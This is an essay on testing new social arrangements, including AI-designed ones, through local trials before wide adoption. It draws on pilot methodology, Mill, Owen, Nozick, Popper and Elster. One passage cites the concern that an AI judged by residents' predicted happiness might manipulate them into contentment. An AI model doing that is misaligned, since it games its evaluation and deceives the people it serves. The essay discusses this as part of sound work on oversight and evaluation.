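# Local trials of new ways of living before global adoption of AI-designed arrangements

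## What a local trial is and what it is asked to show

A local trial tests a social arrangement with a limited group or in a limited place to learn whether others should adopt it. An arrangement is any set of rules, institutions or habits under which people live together, such as a tax scheme, a voting system or a communal household. Governments have run such trials for decades, mostly as policy pilots, and religious and political communities have done so for much longer. Trials may also become useful for AI-designed arrangements, because an AI system could propose one whose merits no human reviewer can determine by reading it.

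Suppose the council of a town of 10,000 people, in a country of 20 million, asks an AI system for a better way to share out work and income. Under the scheme it produces, every adult of working age joins a common register. Software divides paid hours among them each month, up to 25 a week each, and counts looking after children and old people as paid work. Employers pay wages into a town fund, which gives each adult an equal share plus a supplement for jobs that few people want. According to the proposal, unemployment will halve and no household will fall below a set income. The document is several hundred pages long, and the formula for the supplement has dozens of parameters that the system chose by simulation. Economists on the review panel can check the arithmetic, but they cannot tell whether people will still train as nurses, whether shopkeepers will stay, or whether neighbours will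 start to resent each other's hours. A panel member suggests that the town try the scheme for three years before the rest of the country considers it.

The panel faces what AI researchers call the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. One proposed solution is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The panel could hold such a debate about the scheme, but it would have little reason yet to put a town at risk based on the verdict.

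Assessing a scheme on paper is still useful, though. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments, and the models forecast the size of the effects with small errors. The models' stated ranges of uncertainty also contained the true result about as often as they should. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used a model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, and the model was right 78% of the time. It had more trouble with experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. This is a problem for the town, because resentment between neighbours is a matter of norms and is probably what the panel would most like to know about. The panel can learn a good deal from a forecast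 about the parts of the scheme that resemble past experiments, and the reason to run a trial is to learn about the other parts.

### Forms of trial

Trials differ mainly in who lives under the new rules. In a volunteer community, a few dozen households might agree to pool their work and wages, and anyone who dislikes the idea doesn't join. In a randomised policy pilot, a government chooses by lottery who comes under the new policy. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, describes one such pilot at its design stage. The scheme would offer advisers and financial incentives to low-wage workers at six sites, with random assignment, to test whether those who received the help kept their jobs longer and advanced further than those who did not.

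A special zone is a territory where a state allows different rules on matters such as tax, courts or labour, and which people and firms can then move into. A regulatory sandbox is narrower. A regulator lets firms test a new product on real customers, under supervision and with some of the usual rules relaxed. The UK Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries on policy, says sandboxes work best where regulation is uncertain and there is high potential for innovation, so that live testing reveals things a consultation or a pilot would miss. A sandbox could test the town's software for allotting hours, but it could hardly test the whole scheme, because the scheme changes how people live and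 not just what they buy.

Online communities are the easiest setting for a trial. A forum or gaming group can adopt a new voting rule in an afternoon, and many other groups can each try a different variant. But such a trial covers only part of its members' lives, because they earn their living and raise their children elsewhere, under other rules.

The invented town does not fit neatly into any of these. Only its council volunteered, and some of its residents voted for the other side.

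*From Firms to Computation* (2025) proposes a larger version of local trials, in which several partly overlapping jurisdictions each try their own rules for governing AI and researchers compare the results on standard measures. According to the paper, places would more quickly find rules that suit them, and no single interest could easily capture all the decision-making bodies at once. The standard measures do not exist yet, and the paper leaves developing them to future work.

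### Two questions put to a trial

People want to learn two things from a trial: whether the arrangement does what its designers promised, and whether it is good to live under. One can be true without the other. After three years, a scheme could have met every target, halving unemployment in the town and leaving no household below the income floor, yet residents might still hate having a program tell them each month when they will work. Or most residents may say they don't want the old system back, even though the scheme missed its targets.

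Official pilots mostly test whether a policy does what it promises. Jowell distinguishes impact pilots, which test whether a policy has its intended effects, from process pilots, which test how best to deliver it, and notes that many pilots attempt both. In the town, an impact pilot would measure unemployment and household income, and a process pilot would check whether the software allots hours on time and whether employers can work with it. Jowell also wants interviews with the people who receive and provide a service. These come closer to finding out what living under a policy is like, but their purpose is still to improve a policy whose aims the government has already chosen.

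Measurement cannot supply those aims. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that experiments on populations of AI agents can show whether the agents keep to the objectives people have specified, but not whether those objectives are legitimate. The same limit applies to trials in human towns. If the council never listed the freedom to turn down a shift among its goals, no amount of unemployment data will reveal the omission. Living under the scheme might reveal it, which is the idea behind John Stuart Mill's phrase "experiments in living".

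Residents' answers are evidence of whether an arrangement is good to live under, but they need particular care when an AI designed it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, considers a related case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. If people judge an AI system's plans by its prediction of how happy future people will be with the results, the system may find it easier to manipulate those future people into being happy than to produce results worth being happy about. The Center tentatively proposes that people outside the world under evaluation should judge it, so that manipulating the inhabitants gains nothing. It acknowledges that these outsiders may have different preferences from anybody who lives there. For the town, this is a reason to ask both residents and visitors, and to investigate any wide gap between their answers.

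Some pilots are not meant to answer either question. The word "pilot" is used broadly, and the Cabinet Office's *Testing and piloting services* (2021) lists policy trials, proofs of concept, scoping phases and "test and learns" alongside pilots in the strict sense. PIRU, a British policy research unit, points out that governments also run pilots to start a policy early in some places, to show other places how to do it, or to work out how to put it into operation. These aims can be sensible, but they assume the policy will go ahead. Jowell would keep the word for a rigorous early evaluation made while the policy can still change, and he regards a pilot as redundant if ministers have already fixed the policy and how to deliver it. He also records that governments sometimes use pilots to put off a decision they would prefer not to take. Before the town begins, it is worth asking what result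 would lead the country to drop the scheme, because if no result would, the three years will launch the scheme rather than test whether to adopt it.

### Finding something to compare the town with

Suppose unemployment in the town falls from 6% to 3% over the three years, just as the proposal said. To credit the scheme with the fall, the panel has to know what would have happened without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. They estimate it with a *control group*, people or places that resemble those in the trial but keep the old rules; here, a similar town nearby. If unemployment in that town fell from 6% to 4% over the same period, the estimated effect of the scheme is the difference between the two changes:

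(3 − 6) − (4 − 6) = −1 percentage point.

Two thirds of the apparent success would have happened without the arrangement. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the towns are alike. If a large warehouse had opened in the trial town in the second year, it might explain the remaining point as well. A trial has *internal validity* if the arrangement, rather than something like the warehouse, caused the difference that the researchers measured.

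The best protection is a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who comes under the arrangement. For example, forty towns might apply and a lottery pick twenty. Warehouses will still open, but they are about as likely to open in either group, so with enough towns their effects roughly cancel out. Jowell calls this the most robust method available, but found that Britain used it sparingly for social policy and that most British pilots compared matched areas instead.

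The panel could not test this scheme in a single town by holding the lottery among its residents. If half the residents cut their week to 25 hours, employers would offer some of the spare hours to the other half, and the trial would change its own control group. An effect like this on people outside the arrangement is called a *spillover*. The term also covers effects that participants have on one another, as when one family accepts the scheme more readily because the neighbours have. Jowell therefore recommends drawing lots among areas when a policy works on a whole area.

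Although the town has ten thousand people, it is closer to a sample of one for judging the scheme, because they share one council, one set of employers and the same chance events, and the scheme applies to all of them together. Researchers also cannot rerun the town from the same starting point under different rules. Under Törnberg's proposal for AI agents, they can place matched populations of agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, under different rules and repeat the comparison many times. In human societies, as Törnberg notes, institutions vary along with the people, resources and history of each place, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one rule.

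### Where a trial fits in the decision

Somebody still has to decide what to do with the evidence a trial produces. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposed an "open agency" model for consequential tasks of this sort, in which several AI systems draft competing plans, separate systems criticise and compare them, and people use that advice to choose one. Other systems carry out the plan in bounded steps, with set budgets and schedules, and independent monitors report the results so that people can revise it.

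A local trial would give the people who choose, and their advisers, evidence that does not come from the system that designed the plan. For this to work, the system that designed the town's scheme should not pick the comparison town or write the questions for residents. Jowell similarly advises ministers that those closest to a policy should consider keeping their distance from decisions about how to test it and publish the findings. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that assessment should inform goals as well as the means of reaching them. If the trial shows that residents care more about refusing shifts than about the income floor, the right response may be to change the targets and ask for new plans instead of adjusting the supplement.

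### From one town to everyone

If the comparison is sound, the trial meets its targets and the residents are content, the country must decide whether to adopt the arrangement, and eventually every country may have to. *Global adoption* means that everyone the arrangement could apply to lives under it, and it differs from the trial in several ways.

The people in a local trial differ from people elsewhere. A result has *external validity* to the extent that it holds for other people, places, scales or times, and governments have sometimes doubted that results carry over even between neighbours. The Home Office tested court orders that put drug-using offenders into treatment at three sites in England and Wales, and judged them a success. The Scottish Executive still ran its own pilots, in Glasgow and Fife, before introducing the orders across Scotland. The results were encouraging, but some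 of the pilot areas lacked suitable treatment facilities. For the invented town the larger worry is *selection*, a systematic difference between the people in a trial and the people to whom others want to apply its result. A council that asks an AI system to redesign its labour market is unusual, and its voters may be unusually willing to put up with the consequences.

The scale also differs. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant population living under an arrangement, from 0 to 1. For the town it is 10,000 divided by 20 million, or 0.0005, so the town barely affects the country's prices and wages. If it runs short of nurses because local nurses now work 25 hours, it can hire from the next town. If every town cuts its hours, no town has spare nurses, and the price of nursing rises everywhere. Economists call this a *general-equilibrium effect*, a change in prices, wages, norms or politics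 that appears only when coverage is large. The scheme's total effect therefore has a local part and a general part, and a trial in one town measures almost none of the general part.

Most policies take time to work, and Jowell warns that a trial that stops too soon can make a sound policy look like a failure. The panel would like to observe the *steady state*, which is how the scheme works once people and institutions have adjusted to it. By then, for example, employers have rewritten their contracts and school-leavers choose their training with the scheme in mind. Three years is short for that, particularly as everyone knows when the trial will end. A nineteen-year-old deciding whether to study medicine will be thinking about the forty years after it. A short trial can also make a faulty policy look sound, because early enthusiasm can hide the faults. *Eliciting latent knowledge* offers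 an analogy for the worst case, in which people breathe a slightly altered atmosphere and go wrong so slowly that an observer cannot tell until the consequences are too subtle to trace.

Global adoption would remove the alternatives that exist during a local trial. During the trial, a resident who cannot stand the allotted hours can take a job in the next town. This protects her, but it also makes the scheme look better than it is, since the final survey will reach only the people who stayed. Once every town has the scheme, she will have to live under it, however unhappy she is. There will also be no comparison towns, so if incomes stagnate twenty years later, nobody will be able to point to a place that kept the old rules and did better. That would matter less if people were good at recognising an ideal society. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues that generation after generation has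 been confident that it could do so, and wrong in ways that its descendants found obvious. Those descendants could compare their own society with others, past and present, but after global adoption only the past ones would be left.

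## Mill's experiments in living and the case for judging a way of life by living it

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), the British philosopher and economist, sets out the idea of experiments in living in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he applies his earlier argument for free speech to conduct.

Mill's argument for free speech starts from human fallibility. A silenced opinion may be true or partly true, and even a false one reminds people of their reasons for the accepted view. Mill claims that the same reasons apply when people act on their opinions, provided they do so at their own risk. People are as fallible about how to live as about other things, and their beliefs about it are mostly half-truths. So while people remain imperfect, a society benefits from different ways of life as well as different opinions, and the worth of these ways of life "should be proved practically,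 when any one thinks fit to try them".

Mill treats custom as "presumptive evidence" of what earlier people learned from experience, and thinks it deserves some deference. But their experience may have been narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the custom may not suit a person of different character or circumstances. Mill also argues that people who follow a custom merely because it is the custom get no practice in judging or choosing, even when the custom is sound and suits them. He thinks these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use. He would presumably have made the same objection to a town that shared out its work by a new scheme only because an AI system recommended it.

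Mill's point about variety of character matters most for generalising from a trial. He compares people to plants that cannot all thrive in one climate, and says that a life which stimulates one person can crush another. He also doubts that fitting a man with a life is any easier than fitting him with boots, which must be made to his measure or chosen from a whole warehouse. He hopes that free experiment will show, in time, which unusual practices deserve to become customs, but he sees no reason to build all human existence on one pattern or a few. On this view, there are strong reasons to run a trial but very few to extend a successful arrangement to everyone, because its success shows only that it is good for the people who tried it, and perhaps for others like them.

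Mill sets the limit at harm to others. A writer may claim in the press that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish him for saying so to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. Likewise, people may experiment on themselves without legal penalties or moral pressure from their neighbours, as long as they injure nobody else. A household that pools its income easily meets this condition. The invented town does not, because residents who opposed the scheme would also have to live under it.

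### Mill's breakdown as evidence against Bentham

Mill does not explain in that chapter how living a certain way could prove anything about it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), found an answer in his biography. On her reading, people test a *conception of the good* (a view of what makes a life worth living) by holding it sincerely and living by it. Mill had done this before he was old enough to choose such a view for himself.

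Jeremy Bentham held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and he measured pleasures by amount, chiefly by how intense they are and how long they last. Mill's father James, an ally of Bentham, brought up his son on these principles. The boy began Greek at three and political economy at thirteen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*. His education followed Bentham's psychology of association (*John Stuart Mill*, in the same encyclopedia), which explained character by the links people form between ideas and feelings. On this theory, if teachers attached pleasure to the general good early enough, the child would grow up wanting the general good.

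In 1826, aged twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once, and realized he would not. In his *Autobiography*, excerpted in Liberty Fund's *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, he compares himself to a well-equipped ship with a rudder "but no sail". He knew which feelings would make him happy, but knowing this did not make him feel them, and he blamed his education. He recovered over the next few years with the help of poetry and friends such as Thomas Carlyle and Samuel Coleridge. He came to believe that happiness depends on feeling and imagination, and that some pleasures are higher in kind than others.

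Anderson, quoted in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser 2024), holds that a conception of the good must offer a perspective on oneself that is "personally compelling" and able to explain and resolve a crisis. Unhappiness alone would not refute Bentham's view, since anybody can fall ill or lose a friend, but the view failed Mill on both counts. Its goals no longer moved him, and it could neither explain why someone raised exactly as it recommended had stopped wanting anything nor offer a remedy. On his later view, the collapse came from an education that trained analysis and neglected feeling, which also explained why poetry helped. For Anderson, then, the evidence against a conception of the good is strongest when a person has really lived by it and meets a crisis that it cannot explain, while a rival view explains both the crisis and the recovery.

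Bentham's followers could reply that Mill broke down because his father, James Mill, overworked him as a child. The Stanford entry mentions intellectual and emotional stress, and a breakdown caused by stress would not refute Bentham's philosophy. Anderson's test partly answers this objection, because an explanation must also cover Mill's recovery, which he did not attribute to rest. But the main evidence is Mill's own account, which he wrote long after he had turned against Bentham's psychology.

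Mill was also the judge of his own experiment. During the crisis he carried on with his usual work out of habit, so an observer might have noticed nothing wrong, and only he could report that his goals no longer mattered to him. It is harder to judge an arrangement this way when many people live under it together and disagree about it. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines such a case, the systems of free labour that replaced slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She treats them as experiments in living, and argues that people are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected can help construct and interpret the experiment. A planter could judge free labour by the size of the harvest, but the freed people contested the terms of the work and so shaped what their societies understood by freedom. For the town, this is a reason to let residents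 write some of the survey questions as well as answer them.

### Experiments as a basis for politics, and when they go wrong

Anderson's 1991 article is about what is good for a person. Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, extends the idea to political justification. Many liberal philosophers hold that political rules are legitimate when they rest on reasons all citizens can share. Muldoon connects this approach with the pressure to fit in that worried Mill. He proposes justifying a political culture instead by people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. He argues that in larger experiments, people explore what they owe one another as well as what is good for each of them. The process never finishes, and it includes "a permanent competition of perspectives", in a phrase Schliesser quotes.

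If Muldoon is right, a trial cannot justify an arrangement permanently, because the arrangement stays justified only while people can still try something else. An arrangement might therefore do well enough in trials to deserve adoption everywhere, then lose part of its justification once everyone had adopted it. But his proposal has a gap, because people need rules about who may leave and what counts as harm before they can experiment, and it is hard to see how the experiments could justify those rules.

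People outside an experiment may also decide that it has gone badly wrong. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, imagines a small town where a man called John openly takes up a practice that most residents think immoral. Some want to gather at his house, shouting and banging pots. Others would ostracise him until he gives it up. A few plan to talk to him individually, and a few more will keep away from him and advise others to do the same. Mill's principles permit the private arguments and avoidance but rule out the two organised campaigns, because their purpose is to punish. Swan points out that if enough people avoid John separately, he ends up about as isolated as if they had planned it. He may also give in to a stream of well-meant arguments just to get some peace.

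Swan's solution is that Mill wants people to respect one another's individuality, not to guarantee that it survives. A neighbour respects John if she argues with him honestly, even if she changes his mind, and disrespects him if she deliberately deceives him, even if he sees through it. This may settle what the neighbours are entitled to do, but a trial is also meant to produce evidence, and for that purpose the effects of their behaviour matter more than their intentions. If John stops because nobody will drink with him, the town learns how much loneliness he can bear, but nothing about the practice itself. Social pressure can also make a practice look better than it is, because a close-knit commune may shun a member who says that things are going badly. A useful trial may therefore need more tolerance, from both participants and outsiders, than Mill's principle demands.

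### Owen's villages

Well before *On Liberty*, Robert Owen (1771–1858), a cotton manufacturer who became a leading socialist, ran whole communities as experiments. At New Lanark, his mill village in Scotland, he housed and educated his workers better than other employers did, delayed child labour, and made a great deal of money. Schliesser shows that Owen saw himself as testing principles about how surroundings form character, and saw the village as only a partial application of them. Owen declared the principles valid for all times, persons and circumstances, but he did not publish his procedures or data. He also had the villagers' children taught his principles from a very early age, so if they grew up content with the village, their contentment was partly a product of the experiment.

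New Harmony, in Indiana, was a bolder attempt. Owen bought the village in 1825 from George Rapp's followers, a German religious community that had owned its goods in common and prospered there for about ten years. He invited almost anyone willing to come, and several hundred people did. They adopted one constitution after another, declared full equality early in 1826, and split into separate groups. By 1827 the common enterprise had collapsed. Owen decided it had failed because he had tried too early to unite strangers with no education for communal life. Josiah Warren, a member who later became one of the first individualist anarchists, thought the demand for unity had driven people apart.

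Mill was not an Owenite, but he wanted schemes like Owen's to be tried. Liberty Matters' *Mill and Experimentation* (2015) draws three conditions from his economic writings: people must join voluntarily, the trial must be on a moderate scale, and if it works it must spread by example. In *Chapters on Socialism*, Mill contrasts this approach with that of revolutionaries who would put a country's whole economy under one central authority all at once, without trying it first. He thought a jointly owned village of two to four thousand people would be easier to manage than many companies.

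Mill was cautious about what a successful village would show. He thought the hardest problem would be measuring one kind of work against another, much like the problem the invented town gives its software. He expected quarrels over this, but few at first among hand-picked members who badly wanted the experiment to succeed. A plan for society, however, has to suit average people and those well below average. Mill also insisted on a fair comparison. His *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) compares communism at its best with private property "not as it is, but as it might be made". By that standard, the town's panel should compare the scheme with a decent reform of the existing rules as well as with the town next door.

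### The objection from Marx and Engels

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels dismissed colonies like Owen's as "small experiments, necessarily doomed to failure". They argued that the founders invent a society before the historical conditions for it exist, reject political action, and have to appeal to the rich for sympathy and money. If this is right, the collapse of New Harmony is weak evidence about communism under other conditions.

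Marx and Engels were not always so dismissive. In 1845 Engels published a survey of communist colonies, most of them in America, including Rapp's, as proof that communism could work. In 1864 Marx praised workers' co-operative factories as great social experiments which had shown that large-scale production did not need a class of masters, though he added that they would never transform the economy while they remained small and scattered. This later position is easier to defend than the one in the *Manifesto*. A colony can prove that something is possible even if its example never spreads. The surrounding economy can also ruin a colony that would have worked in a different one. Jon Elster later raised this difficulty against the piecemeal reform that Karl Popper favoured.

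Still, if a theory predicts that every small trial will fail, most of the evidence available before a revolution cannot count against it. As Mill said of the revolutionaries, people who would stake a whole society on an untested opinion must have great confidence in their own wisdom and care rather little about other people's suffering.

### Nozick's framework

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick gives up the search for a single best society, because he doubts that one kind of life would be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. He asks the reader to imagine any world, with any inhabitants. Everyone in it can imagine another world and move there, and so can everyone in the new world. Only worlds that nobody wants to leave will last. No group can exploit the others for long, because the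 others would leave, and each person ends up with roughly what his or her presence is worth to the rest.

Real people cannot create their neighbours by imagining them, they know little about life in other places, and one community can harm another. Nozick's practical version is a framework in which people may found any community they like, join any that will admit them, and leave. A community inside it can be communist, strictly religious or anything else its members accept, even if the framework is libertarian. Some central authority has to settle disputes between communities and protect the right to leave.

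Nozick supports his framework by distinguishing two ways of arriving at a good society. With a *design device*, somebody works out one society and builds it. With a *filter device*, people generate many candidates and remove those that turn out badly. Nozick thinks that designers know far too little about human beings to get a society right in one attempt, whereas a filter can work even if nobody can describe the desired result in advance. In his framework, people filter communities by trying them, changing what they dislike and abandoning what they cannot fix. Owen used a design device at New Lanark, and a council would be using one if it took a single finished scheme from an AI system. The same system could support a filter device by drafting fifty different schemes for fifty groups of volunteers.

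Nozick's filter can select only from the communities that people try, and it favors whatever makes them stay. Members may stay because life there is good or because leaving would cost them their home and family, and membership numbers can't distinguish the two. Members may also leave an otherwise admirable community because it is poor. So Nozick's framework needs first-person evidence, of the kind Anderson looks for, about why people left or stayed.

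### What one life or one colony can prove

Anderson and Nozick both rely on the judgement of people who have lived under an arrangement, but the arrangement may have changed those people's standards. A woman who values privacy might join a commune and, after five years, no longer miss having it. She may have learned that privacy matters less than she thought, or she may just have stopped noticing what she lost. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill leaves comparisons between two pleasures to people who have experienced both. That helps, but the order of their experiences may affect their judgement, so it would be wise to ask people who left a commune as well as people who joined one, and see whether they agree.

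A better reply comes from Mill's own life. His father set out to form the standards by which Mill would judge his life, but Mill still broke down, so training has limits. This suggests that when residents have been taught to approve of an arrangement, their reports of misery should count heavily against it, and their reports of contentment should count much less in its favor, as with the children of New Lanark.

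A community can also fail for reasons unrelated to its principle. New Harmony took in almost all comers, and Owen was away for much of its first year. Rapp's followers had earlier made common property work in the same village, so neither the site nor common ownership alone can explain the collapse. But the Rappites were also devout, disciplined and celibate, and comparing two communities cannot show which of these differences mattered. Later studies of how long communes survive can better show this because they compare many communes. The way a community fails also matters, since quarrels over who does which work are evidence against its plan for sharing work, while a flood is not.

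Mill and New Harmony are single cases, and how much a single case proves depends on the claim. Owen said that his principles held for everyone. One clear failure is evidence against that claim, but no single success could establish it. One good example is enough to show that some people can live well with their property in common, and Rapp's community provides it. The country watching the invented town needs to know whether most people would live well under the scheme, which takes many trials and an honest record of each. Mill wanted the state to act as a "central depository" for such records so that each experimenter could learn from the others, and he objected to governments that tolerated no experiments but their own.

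## Why an arrangement can work locally and fail when everyone adopts it, or the reverse

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that governments should reform society in small steps, because they can learn from each step and undo it. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, replied that small steps often teach reformers the wrong lesson. Their disagreement matters for the invented town, because a country that copied its scheme would be using one town's result to predict what would happen nationwide.

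### Popper's case for small reforms

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasts the utopian engineer, who remodels a whole society according to a blueprint, with the piecemeal engineer, who changes one institution at a time, watches what happens and adjusts. He preferred piecemeal work because it resembles science, where people make progress by finding their mistakes (*Karl Popper*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

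Popper thought that nobody could foresee all the effects of a large change, so utopian planners end up improvising, which he called "unplanned planning". If many institutions change together, the planners also cannot tell which change had which effect. A plan for everything gives a few people great power, so critics fall silent and the planners stop hearing about their own errors. Popper feared that the planners would eventually try to mould people to fit the new society.

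Popper adds, in a passage reproduced on the web page *popper reality*, that few people, if any, could judge whether a blueprint for a whole society would work or how much suffering it would involve. He says blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts, are comparatively simple and do little damage if they go wrong. Herzl Baruch reads Popper as allowing a government to act on a scientific theory only if it can return to the old policy once experience refutes the theory.

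The town's scheme is piecemeal only in that it affects few people. It changes working hours, wages and the status of care all at once. If nurses leave, the panel won't know whether the 25-hour limit or the common fund drove them away. Popper would presumably have told the council to start with one part, such as paying people for care.

### Elster's three gradients

Elster, in *The Possibility of Rational Politics* (1987), agrees with Popper that theory cannot predict the long-run effects of changing a whole society. Economists have many partial theories that each work while other things stay constant, but these do not add up to a theory of what happens when everything changes together. But Elster denies that cautious trial and error can fill this gap. He compares it to climbing a gradient: a walker who only ever steps uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, and may never find the mountain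 across the valley.

Elster's cautious reformer introduces a package of measures one at a time, tries them in a few institutions before extending them to all, and judges their long-term effects by their short-term ones. At each step she continues if the results are good and stops if they turn bad.

Measures that depend on one another may do harm when introduced one at a time, even if they would do good together. Elster imagines someone who believes that an economy would do better without trade unions, employers' associations or any other organised economic group, and who cautiously removes monopolies sector by sector to see whether competition brings the promised benefits. Elster objects by quoting the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, who published the *theorem of the second best* in 1956. An economy is efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing,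 only if several conditions all hold. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition cannot be met, meeting more of the others does not necessarily improve matters and may make them worse.

For example, suppose a single factory supplies fertiliser and pollutes a river. It can sell q tonnes a day at a price of 10 − q per tonne, and each tonne costs 2 to make and does 3 of damage. The factory makes the most profit by selling 4 tonnes at a price of 6. The value of the fertiliser to its buyers, minus production costs and damage, is then 12. Now the council considers two reforms:

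| Reform | Tonnes sold | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 |
| Competition only | 8 | 8 |
| Pollution tax of 3 only | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Both | 5 | 12.5 |

Competition alone makes fertiliser cheap and doubles the pollution, while the tax alone leads a monopolist who already sells too little to cut sales further. A council that tried either reform first would see a loss, abandon it, and never discover that the two together are an improvement. Elster makes a similar point about the Eastern European market reforms of his day, in which consumer goods markets might disappoint without financial markets to support them.

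This is a reason for the town to try the whole scheme at once, against Popper's advice. But Popper is right that the panel would then struggle to learn which part had which effect. Several towns could each try a different combination of parts, although even a scheme with five parts has 32 combinations.

Elster's example of changing one institution at a time is the firm that its workers own and control. Suppose a few such firms do well in an economy of ordinary companies. Their workers may be trying harder because they know they are in an experiment (the *Hawthorne effect*), and the extra effort would fade if every firm were a cooperative. The first cooperatives may also attract unusually skilled and motivated people, or unstable people and reckless risk-takers. Banks may refuse them loans that a conventional firm would get, while sympathisers may rescue them in a crisis.

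The cooperatives and other firms also affect each other. If a cooperative trains its workers well and they leave for jobs elsewhere, it pays for the training and its competitors get the benefit. In an economy of cooperatives, another cooperative would get the benefit, so an isolated one may fail even though a whole system would thrive. Alternatively, cooperatives might be good at copying inventions but bad at making them. A few could then prosper by copying conventional firms, but if every firm were a cooperative, there would be much less to copy.

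Apart from the Hawthorne effect, all of these can push the result in either direction. A government therefore has to find out which ones affect each pilot, because marking down every pilot by a standard amount would not correct for them.

A trial's early results may come from the change itself and disappear once the arrangement settles. For this reason, Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, separated the effects of becoming democratic from the effects of being democratic. Early results can be worse than later ones because upheaval is disruptive, but Elster explains that they can also be better. Suppose the old system is good at creating resources and the new one is good at using them. A country that switches will do well for a while on what the old system built up, then settle at a lower level than before. In the town, the scheme would rely in its first years on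 nurses who trained under the old rules, and a longer trial would help show whether it can produce its own. For the same reason, one American income experiment promised some families three years of payments and others five.

Elster also thinks that institutions change what people want. He would judge a reform by how well the new institutions work with the new preferences, not with the ones people had at the start. This is reasonable, since people who grew up with the scheme would live under it the longest. But this standard also raises Popper's worry about moulding people again, along with the problem of the New Lanark children.

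Elster concludes that small experiments are too inconclusive, and that societies may need large, long ones to find the best arrangements. He then asks why citizens would agree to take part when the benefits may come much later, if at all. He answers that people will accept the burdens of a reform if they believe it is just. Campaigners for women's suffrage, for example, did not need a pilot to show that it would improve government, because they found the exclusion of women degrading in itself. This argument offers little support for the town's scheme, which is promoted mainly on a forecast about unemployment and income.

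Elster concedes that incremental planning is "a good recipe for avoiding disasters". Anyone who fears a ruinous reform more than a missed opportunity could therefore accept all of his arguments and still side with Popper. But incremental planning only avoids disasters that show up while the reform is small.

### The part of the effect that a small trial leaves out

The difference between local and global results can be written down. Let Y(a, c) be a person's outcome, such as income or satisfaction with life. Here a is 1 if the person lives under the arrangement and 0 if not, and c is coverage. The town's coverage is close to zero, so a sound trial there estimates

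Y(1,0) − Y(0,0).

The country wants to compare a world in which everyone has the scheme with a world in which nobody does:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)].

The last bracket is the change in a participant's outcome when everybody else joins too. If it is large and negative, an arrangement that succeeded in a trial can fail nationally, and the reverse can happen if it is large and positive.

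Statisticians call the left-hand side the *global average treatment effect*. Faridani and Niehaus (2022), in *Linear estimation of global average treatment effects*, point out that when a trial covers only some people, researchers observe neither full adoption nor no adoption and have to infer the results of both. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) notes that they generally cannot do this without assumptions about how people affect one another. Using the notation Y(a, c) already requires one such assumption, that only the share of people under the arrangement matters and not who they are. This assumption would fail if, for example, the results depended on whether a town's only doctor joined.

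People easily confuse the two effects, as the debate about social media and teenagers shows. In many randomised trials, people who gave up social media for a few weeks became only slightly happier, and critics have taken this as evidence that social media did not cause the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that these trials don't test that claim, because a participant quits while nearly all her friends carry on. The trials compare Y(0,1) with Y(1,1), but the critics' claim depends on Y(0,0), the outcome if teenagers had never taken up social media in large numbers.

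Felton lists several ways other people's use of social media could harm a teenager who abstains. Friends may show her the content anyway, and if they become depressed, their depression may spread to her. They may arrange their social lives online and leave her out, and schools and other institutions may start to operate as if everybody is online. Felton does not claim that social media caused the decline, and none of this proves that it did, but the small effects in the trials are only weak evidence that it didn't.

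Felton also points out that quitting after years of use is not the same as never having joined, which counts against Popper's confidence that changes can be undone. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep the habit after she closes her accounts. Similarly, the town could repeal its scheme and still have residents who resent one another's hours.

### Two arrangements with opposite results

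The first example is a hypothetical system of care credits, which fails in a small, scattered trial but works when everyone adopts it. People who look after a neighbour's child earn credits that they can spend with any other member. Running the system costs each member 2 a year. If a share c of the people she deals with accept the credits, a member gains 10c a year, or 10c − 2 after costs. Non-members neither gain nor lose. In a trial that covers 5% of the population, spread thinly across the country, each member loses 1.5. At 20% coverage members break even, and at full coverage each gains 8.

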